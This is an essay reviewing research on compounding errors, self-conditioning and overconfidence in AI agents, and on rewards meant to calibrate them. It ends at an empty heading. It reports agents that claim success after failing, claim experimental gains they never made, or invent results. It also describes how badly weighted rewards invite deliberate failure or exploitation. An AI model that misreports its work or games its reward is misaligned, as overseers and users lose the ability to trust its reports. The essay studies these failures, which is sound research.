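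The results were worse on the language task, in which a small version of GPT-2 had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, its shortfall grew with the number of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, so that $\log|\Pi|$ isn't constant. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew with the length of the string, though weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity. If this explanation is right, it probably applies to many real jobs too, since a long software project usually requires keeping track of more than a short one.

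Foster and colleagues expect that questioning the expert often helps in practice for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one of their constructions, the expert's first step is very hard to copy, but a bad first step is easy to correct. A learner that has only recordings must master the first step, whereas one trained with DAgger can learn to correct the mistake at the second. Results also differ by field. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) note in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that an imitator's errors can compound exponentially in robots and other systems with continuous movements.

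### Teachers that make mistakes

Developers often get better results by having a student model practise on its own output, although the theory suggests that this should add little to learning from recordings. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. The title is a reply to that of an earlier paper, and Adam Block co-wrote both. The explanation assumes an imperfect teacher. At each step, with probability $1-\eta$, the teacher does what an ideal expert would do, and otherwise it makes a random slip. The goal is for the student to do as well as the ideal expert.

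With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$, in proportion to

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}.$$

Long recordings without a mistake are rare. If the teacher makes a mistake on 1% of steps, about 37% of its 100-step recordings contain no mistakes, but only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-step recordings do. After a mistake, a recording may never return to the situations an ideal expert would have reached, so the student's training data has very few examples of how to handle the late stages of a task that has gone well.

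A student that can question the teacher doesn't have this problem. It can reach a late stage on its own and ask the teacher what to do there. Any one answer may be a slip, but over many rounds the student can tell slips from the ideal choice. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows no faster than the square of the task's length if the student knows how the slips are distributed. If the ideal expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and slips are not too common or too concentrated on one action, the student doesn't need to know their distribution and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the task's length.

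For language models, the usual way to query a teacher is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's response. This resembles DAgger with a teacher model in place of the human expert, and it is practical because the teacher model can compute these probabilities for millions of tokens.

Sriraman and colleagues first tested their theory on adding 31 numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. The teacher was a small network that wrote out its working and was almost always right. With this teacher, students learned fastest from recordings of its work. The researchers then gave each of the teacher's tokens a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and made every token after the first replacement random. At that rate, even 31 correct tokens in a row would occur only about once in a thousand attempts.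 Students that learned from these recordings made no progress, even after more than a million demonstrations, and neither did students trained by standard on-policy distillation. Two versions of the researchers' own method reached perfect accuracy. The main difference from standard distillation is that the student always picks its most probable token when it practises, as it will in use.

The second test used school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a student about a quarter of its size. When the teacher sampled normally, it solved 60% of the problems, and every on-policy method did much better than training on recordings. The student was too small to represent the teacher, and this failure of realizability may explain the gap more than noise does. When the teacher sampled at a temperature of 4, its text was so random that it solved no problems, and only one version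 of the new method taught the student to solve any.

These tests support the theory, but their noise is far heavier and simpler than a good teacher's mistakes. Practising on its own output may help a student for another reason. According to a summary of *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, most of the gains come from making the student less likely to choose improbable tokens, and the student can achieve them without useful guidance from a teacher.

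Developers can also combine the two kinds of data. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes a method for software agents in which a student model begins a repair and a stronger model finishes it. The stronger model takes over either at a random point or when the student gets off track. This produces a demonstration of how to continue from the position the student reached, including any mistakes it has made. The developers discard attempts that fail the tests for the repair.

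### Long texts from base models

The theory leaves open whether real language models drift away from human text as they write. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this with entropy, the average log loss that a model would incur on text drawn from its own probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. A model has calibrated entropy if it is as uncertain about its own text as its log loss on human text implies:

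$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ the distribution of human text.

Researchers gave the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem to models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models, most of them base models, continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. On human-written text, the models' log loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. On their own text, entropy started close to that level and then rose. Earlier research had found that text also becomes less coherent as entropy rises.

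Larger models are barely better in this respect when they write prose. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as model size to the power of −0.05 for the Wikipedia passages and stories, and −0.3 for code. A model 100 times as large would therefore have a gap about 20% smaller on prose and 75% smaller on code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often rare items occur. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it generates something it saw only once in training. Prose contains so many rare words that a larger training set keeps adding new ones. In code, rare items make up less of the text, so the chance of producing one falls faster as the training set grows. The theory predicts exponents close to the measured ones, but with only three data sets, the match could be partly luck.

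This is the most direct evidence here about imitation alone. It shows that a model with well-calibrated next-token predictions on human text may still be miscalibrated on text it generates. The models became too uncertain, whereas Gao and Ortega predict overconfidence. However, entropy measures how varied the next tokens are, not whether the text is correct.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 and instruction tuning both reduce the drift. Both also raise the log loss on human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that the drift can in principle be corrected without raising the log loss, but the correction would require a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, so it isn't practical.

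### Errors in a model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a task that needs no outside knowledge and no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The models had to give the new total without writing out any working.

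All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so $p^t$, where $p$ is the accuracy on the first turn, overestimated the chance of completing $t$ turns without an error.

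A model's accuracy could fall during a long task because the context grows, and models often handle long inputs less well. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with answers they had written, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is the effect of length. The more errors they added, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

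Increasing model size fixed only the first effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues point out that next-token prediction trains a model to produce the most likely continuation of its context, and a record full of wrong totals most likely continues with another wrong total. Like self-delusion, this happens because the model treats its own output as if someone else had written it, but here the model becomes more likely to make new mistakes rather than relying on a particular earlier one.

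By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this training may have taught them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. The thinking models may therefore have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring their past answers, not by detecting that they were wrong. An agent can't always do this, because a task such as moving a database requires it to rely on its earlier steps.

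Asking the other models to check their answers didn't fully stop self-conditioning. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't either, so reasoning text alone doesn't explain why thinking models avoid it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the household game ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop.

Thinking also let models do more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers without writing out its working, whereas DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, all with an accuracy of at least 80%.

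### Time horizons on real tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures horizons in working time instead of steps. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

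If each minute of human work carries the same independent chance of a failure that the agent doesn't repair, GPT-4's horizon implies a chance of about 18% per minute, Claude Opus 4.5's about 0.2%, and a horizon of 16 hours about 0.07%. LeCun's formula may still describe a given model, but the error rate has fallen so far that the formula doesn't imply that long tasks are impossible.

METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which offers a test of the constant rate. Under the horizon formula, the ratio of the two horizons is the same for every model:

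$$\frac{H_{0.8}}{H_{0.5}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 1 hour and 33 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The model failed at short tasks more often, and at long ones less often, than a constant rate would predict.

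If failure became more likely as a task went on, the ratio would instead be higher. With a chance of failure that rose in proportion to the time already spent, it would be about 0.57, and the 80% horizon would be about 2 hours and 44 minutes. The two measured horizons therefore don't suggest that errors build up over a task.

But they can't rule it out either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the model's 50% horizon is 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, with a constant failure rate within each group. Over all the tasks together, the 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes and the 50% horizon about 4 hours and 46 minutes, almost exactly what METR found. A wide enough spread of difficulty could also hide failure rates that rise during each task. The same figures would arise if agents were most likely to fail early, for instance by misunderstanding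 the job, and became more reliable after a good start. METR also reads both horizons off one curve fitted to all the tasks, so the ratio depends partly on the shape of that curve.

Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each attempt went wrong, or repeating the same tasks many times and extending them step by step, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Even then, the results would describe models trained by both imitation and post-training. Claude Opus 4.5 may avoid compounding errors because imitation never caused them, or because post-training taught it to find and repair them.

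## Whether present agents know when they will fail

Suppose an agent loses 1 point when it asks a person for help, which resolves the task, and 4 points when it fails and nobody notices. If it goes ahead with a probability $p$ of succeeding, it loses $4(1-p)$ points on average, so it should ask whenever $p$ is below 75%. An agent that puts its chances at 77% expects to lose 0.92 points by going ahead, so it never asks. If it actually succeeds only 22% of the time, it loses an average of 3.12 points per task, compared with the 1 point it would lose by asking.

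Most of that loss comes from poor calibration. An agent that knew only its overall success rate of 22% would always ask, for a loss of 1 per task. One that could foresee exactly which tasks it would fail would ask only on those, which would reduce the loss by just 0.22, to 0.78. Discrimination matters much more for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Always asking and always going ahead both give a loss of 1, so knowing its average success rate would not reduce its loss, while perfect foresight would reduce it to 0.25.

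### Forecasts about software repairs

The figures of 77% and 22% are for Gemini 3 Pro in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The copy could read the files but couldn't run the code or the tests.

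| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Almost every estimate was too high on average. The estimates also did poorly at separating good attempts from bad ones, as the AUROC values show (with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them).

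| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, when asked to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models' estimates were slightly better before the work than after it, although the models had less information then. The differences are well within the margin of error, but one task shows how a finished solution could mislead a model. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating copy gave a 45% chance of success, because the work depended on the exact name of an option that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible patch (the proposed change to the code), it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

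Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but these falls did little to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38), so an operator who stopped the attempts with the steepest falls would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at halfway.

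Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad patches. Simple recalibration worked much better for that model. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success, and reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Because the original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, the recalibrated ones must mostly lie close to 35%. An agent using them would correctly ask for help in the opening example, but it still couldn't pick out the patches that most needed review.

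The bug-finding prompt may have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates better at separating failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant for either model on 100 tasks.

Consulting several models didn't solve the problem. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the three models made the same forecast on 87% of tasks before work began, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

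### Learning from failure, and acting on estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a test of whether language models become more cautious after repeated failures at a kind of work, as people normally do. Each model received offers of nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, and it could see the results of all its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

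Over 512 such sequences, every model stayed overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even after repeated failures. Some models still learned to earn money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate and its AUROC hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and earned about nothing.

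Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, nearly all the decisions could be predicted by a threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. The models were somewhat averse to risk but otherwise close to rational, so they lost money mainly because their estimates were too high.

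This differs from what Wang and colleagues found with question answering, where models hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Barkan's models had to write their estimate and then their decision in a single line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The instructions also told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about, a reminder that an agent in the middle of a job doesn't normally get.

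Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found that an agent often recognises an obstacle but doesn't respond to it correctly. They altered tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, so that the agent couldn't properly complete them. In one, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks. It met the full standard in only 26, which meant also stopping in the required way, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. In some of the failures, it may have departed from the prescribed procedure rather than recklessly carried on. The obstacles were also facts about the task that the agent could discover, and these may be easier to recognise than its own mistakes.

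In the last experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. For four of the ten models, the AUROC of the estimates was significantly higher after submission than at the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although Barkan and colleagues had expected training in reasoning to encourage better calibration.

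In Barkan's experiment, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour's, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The experiments used different models and tasks, but they also differed in who made the estimate. Barkan asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour asked an observer, with a prompt that suggested looking for signs of confusion. A change in the average estimate over the course of a task may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the attempt.

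### Research agents that change direction

Results are more encouraging for web research, at least once the agent has finished its work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models (27 billion to 1 trillion parameters) a search engine and a web page reader. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and two collections, one English and one Chinese, whose answers are hard to find online. Each agent attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call.

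Stated confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the fifteen combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. It did better than four measures based on token probabilities. Halfway through an attempt, none of the five signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all five were still below 0.70. Statistical models that combined the five were no better than stated confidence alone.

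Average confidence was 77% halfway through the attempts and 65% at the end, but only 31% succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.34 at the end. The final estimates were good for ranking attempts but much too high to read as probabilities of success. A developer would have to recalibrate them before applying a rule such as "ask when confidence is below 75%".

The 77% figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. In the main experiment, agents estimated how likely the current step was to find relevant information, and an agent can be right that a search will probably find something useful and still get the question wrong. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts with one model about the chance of reaching the correct final answer, and the AUROC again stayed low until near the end. But those prompts were about reaching it along the current path, and the agents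 often left that path.

Li and colleagues call this path switching, and they think it explains why early confidence is so uninformative. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent started with the ambassador clue, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to the Nobel Prize clue at 60%, then tried both clues together at 55%. That search led to a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and confidence rose to 95%. The agent was least confident on the search that led to the answer because its earlier, higher estimates were for approaches it then gave up.

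The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of attempts on the English web questions, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch in an attempt, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Difficult questions could cause both more switching and less useful confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for hard, medium and easy questions, using one model, GLM-4.7. In all three groups, AUROC was near chance just before the last switch (0.49 to 0.57) and much higher five steps after it (0.74 to 0.82). But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of an attempt, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so this comparison can't separate the effect of settling on a path from the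 effect of having nearly finished.

Coding tasks are another test of whether path switching makes early confidence a poor guide, because changes to files are harder to abandon than a search. On Terminal-Bench, agents switched direction 2.1 times per attempt, and confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, which fits that explanation. Humanity's Last Exam fits it less well, since agents switched only 1.3 times per attempt and their early confidence was still a poor guide. The AUROC analysis left out attempts shorter than 11 steps, so the remaining ones may have contained more switches than average, but path switching is probably only part of the reason early confidence did poorly.

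### Restarting instead of intervening

If an agent's confidence halfway through a task is a poor predictor of the outcome, using it to decide when to step in should do little good. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. One checks confidence at every step and, when it falls below 80%, has the agent stop, reflect and make a new plan. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, has it start again, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For the same average number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three sets of questions.

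The error rates of such alarms help explain this. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever confidence is below 90%. Halfway through, it catches 96% of the attempts that go on to fail, but only 64% of its warnings are right. Since 62% of all attempts fail, a warning at that point adds almost no information. At the end, the same alarm catches 76% of failures, and 88% of its warnings are right. Stepping in halfway can also interrupt an agent that was about to change direction on its own.

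A restart also clears earlier errors from the context, which removes a cause of self-conditioning regardless of the agent's confidence. Comparing confidence-based restarts with restarts after randomly chosen attempts would show how much of the gain comes from the confidence signal.

Early signs of failure exist even when the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect them. In a small extra experiment, a newer model, GLM-5.1, monitored GLM-4.7's attempts at the English web questions for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the warnings.

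An agent's internal representations may also help predict whether it will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that its method for predicting success from these representations had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 on three kinds of coding task with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the model's token probabilities. A predictor of this kind can learn from past outcomes which kinds of task tend to fail, so its performance doesn't show that the agent uses the same information.

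### Newer models and undetected mistakes

More capable models still miss many of their mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten such models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of twenty programming requests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request, and submitted its work when it judged the request complete. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agent never learned the results.

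Depending on the model, agents completed 66% to 84% of the requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 67%. After an uncaught mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents ran their own tests before submitting, but these barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

Each model also reviewed 2,180 finished programs. Every incorrect program came with a correct one for the same request by the same author, so a reviewer couldn't do well by recognising difficult requests. On average the reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect programs. The OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs.

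Many of the agents could repair a mistake once they knew there was one. Without any message about the failure, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. After a single message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Starting again from the same code without the message didn't help. Where the message led to a repair, the agent could already fix the error and lacked only the information that something was wrong.

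*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that run machine-learning experiments. In one of its tasks, the agents claimed improvements several times more often than they had made them, and 60% of their follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real.

### Why confidence at the end is useful on some tasks

Whether an agent could judge its own finished work in these studies depended on what it could see and what it had to compare, which is why their results seem to conflict.

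| Study | Work judged | Judge | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Web research | The agent itself, after reading the pages it found | Mean AUROC 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues | Command-line tasks | The agent itself, after seeing the output of its commands | AUROC 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repairs | A second copy that could read the code but not run it | AUROC 0.51 to 0.58 |
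| Cuadron and Gupta | Correct and incorrect programs for the same request | A model that didn't know the author | Right 53% of the time |

The command-line results rule out the simplest explanation, that agents can judge research but not programming. One remaining difference is feedback. An agent can check a page about Bartels to see whether he was a headmaster and an ambassador, and a command often prints an error when it fails, but Kaddour's second copy could judge the patch only by how it looked.

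Feedback of this kind doesn't help if the checks contain the agent's own mistake. An agent that misreads a request will probably write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, and its program will pass. This may be why the agents' own tests helped so little in the chains of requests.

How well an agent can predict its failures also depends on whether it can fix the errors it notices. A coding agent that sees a bug fixes it before submitting, so the bugs that remain are mostly ones it couldn't see. This makes finished programs unusually hard to judge, particularly for a copy of the same model. A research agent that has found nothing convincing often can't fix the problem but still has to answer, so its low final confidence reflects a failure it has already noticed.

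The scores aren't fully comparable either. Recognising easy questions raises an agent's score on both Li's AUROC and the pooled measure that Hathidara examined, but Cuadron and Gupta's pairs remove that advantage.

Customer-service tasks also suggest that feedback matters. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often agents claimed success after failing a task. In domains where only the agent could act on the system, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In telecom support, where the customer could also act on it, they did so in 3%. Customers presumably tell the agent when their phone still doesn't work, but the domains differ in other ways too.

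But good feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration, and Li's agents were still far too confident at the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of its agent tests, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

### How much to blame on imitation

The agents in these studies have all been through post-training, so the results alone can't show how much of their overconfidence comes from imitation. Several results do resemble what the theories of imitation predict. An agent that submits wrong code without comment behaves like the invoice clone. When a model becomes more confident after seeing a finished patch, it may be because the patches in its training text mostly worked, which would resemble self-delusion.

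Reward could explain this equally well. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests gains nothing by admitting doubt, as with answers graded only right or wrong, and it may gain something by always submitting a solution that looks complete. Agents trained purely by imitation would not necessarily state their confidence more accurately, because in Sanz-Guerrero's tests the percentages stated by base models were off by 39 points on average.

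Experiments on short tasks give some reason to suspect that reward-based training harms calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training the same 4-billion-parameter model in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization made calibration worse. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, and the tasks were questions and classifications that didn't require a long sequence of actions.

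It also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in reasoning models. Reinforcement learning left models poorly calibrated before they began to reason. Supervised fine-tuning made finished chains of thought resemble one another, which may make their confidence less useful for choosing between answers. An agent makes decisions both before it starts and after it finishes, so neither kind of training is necessarily better at both points.

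Researchers might settle the matter by giving the base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model the same long tasks, with the same tools and budget. The successive versions of OLMo-3 that G. and Lindsey studied would be a natural choice. The base version would need worked examples in its prompt to use the tools. Since base models are poor at stating their confidence as a percentage, researchers would also have to record its token probabilities and run it on each task several times.

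Reinforcement learning could appear to correct overconfidence just by making the agent better at the tasks. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of success is overconfident by 50 points if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and by 10 points if it succeeds on 60%, although its forecasts are equally uninformative in both cases. To separate forecasting ability from skill at the tasks, all three versions could also forecast the outcomes of one shared set of recorded attempts, and researchers could compare their AUROC within each task.

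The competing explanations predict different results. If reward is the main cause, the fine-tuned version should ask for help about as often as it needs to, and the reinforcement-trained version too rarely. If Gao is right, the fine-tuned version should already ask too rarely, especially when its demonstrators knew things that it doesn't. Researchers could test the effect of this extra knowledge by fine-tuning two copies of the model on demonstrations of the same software repairs, one from a teacher that had seen the correct patch and the other from a teacher that hadn't. Self-delusion should make even the base version more confident after it makes a guess, before it receives any feedback.

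Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If each of the three versions made 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks, there would be 6,000 attempts. At 15 minutes each, about the longest in Kaddour's experiment, they would take 1,500 hours of running time, which researchers could spread over many machines. If all three versions were equally poor at separating successes from failures, the tasks might be part of the cause, because hidden tests sometimes check for behaviour that even a careful programmer couldn't infer from the request.

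## Whether further training repairs miscalibration

Gao expected reinforcement learning to push agents towards calibration, because an agent that is consistently too confident or too cautious earns less reward than a calibrated one. Whether this happens depends on how the training environment rewards or penalizes questions, checks and wrong guesses.

The invoice clone has a 25% chance of picking the right account. If its developers now give it 1 point for a right payment and nothing for a wrong one, a guess earns 0.25 points on average. The table shows what this reward favours in three environments.

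| What happens when the agent asks | Reward for asking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, and the attempt ends | 0 | Never ask |
| A colleague answers at no cost | 1 | Always ask, even when 99% sure |
| A colleague answers at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | Ask when the chance of being right is below 90% |

Gao's claim holds when a colleague answers and asking lowers the reward, provided that 0.1 is a reasonable penalty for taking the colleague's time. Coding tasks with automatic tests are more like the environment where nobody answers, since the agent can't ask a test program what the user wanted. Rewarding success does favour checks that the agent can make by itself. For example, opening a file before deleting it makes success more likely, so training favours it even without a separate reward for caution.

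### Gao's worry about flawed rewards

Gao also warned that a reward rarely captures everything the developers care about, and that hard training on a flawed reward exploits the flaws. For example, if the clone earned its reward whenever a supplier didn't complain, it could learn to overpay. Developers often limit such damage with a penalty for moving away from the model that imitation produced. Training then maximises

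$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original clone, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is useful. If the clone learned to ask about 90% of invoices and spread its remaining payments evenly, the distance $D_{KL}$ would be about 1.76. If it made the useless change of paying everything from account 1, the distance would be only 1.49. Gao proposed looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to calibration and large for all other changes. He doubted that adjusting $\beta$ would be enough, and he didn't say how to write such a penalty.

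The experiments below took another route and put confidence into the reward itself.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is its chance of success, $p$, whether it claims to be 10% or 100% sure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, class this reward as only weakly proper, because honesty gives the same expected reward as any other way of reporting confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such rewards inherently lead to overconfidence.

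A Brier reward favors honest statements of confidence. An agent that states confidence $c$ earns $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the average reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, the agent's probability of success. The average reward is then $1-p(1-p)$.

On its own, this reward invites deliberate failure. An honest agent with a 60% chance of success earns 0.76 on average, but it could earn a full point by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

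$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2.$$

An honest agent now earns $p^2$ on average. This increases with $p$, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

If the Brier term has too much weight, an agent can score better by failing on purpose. With the term counted double, an honest agent with a 30% chance of success would average −0.12, while one that failed deliberately and reported zero confidence would earn zero. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of the point for correctness. The log loss isn't safe at any weight, because on sufficiently hard questions its penalty outweighs the chance of earning the point. They also report that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to give up on some questions in real data sets.

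The RLCR reward has a close connection to the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. Imagine an examiner who draws the threshold $t$ at random, with density $2(1-t)$, and counts the model as abstaining if its stated confidence is below $t$. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

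and a wrong one loses $\int_0^c 2t\,dt = c^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that any positive weighting of the thresholds also rewards both accuracy and honesty, provided that the average is finite. A developer can therefore choose which thresholds matter most. They also construct rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and find that the trained models tend to err in the corresponding direction.

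### What RLCR achieved

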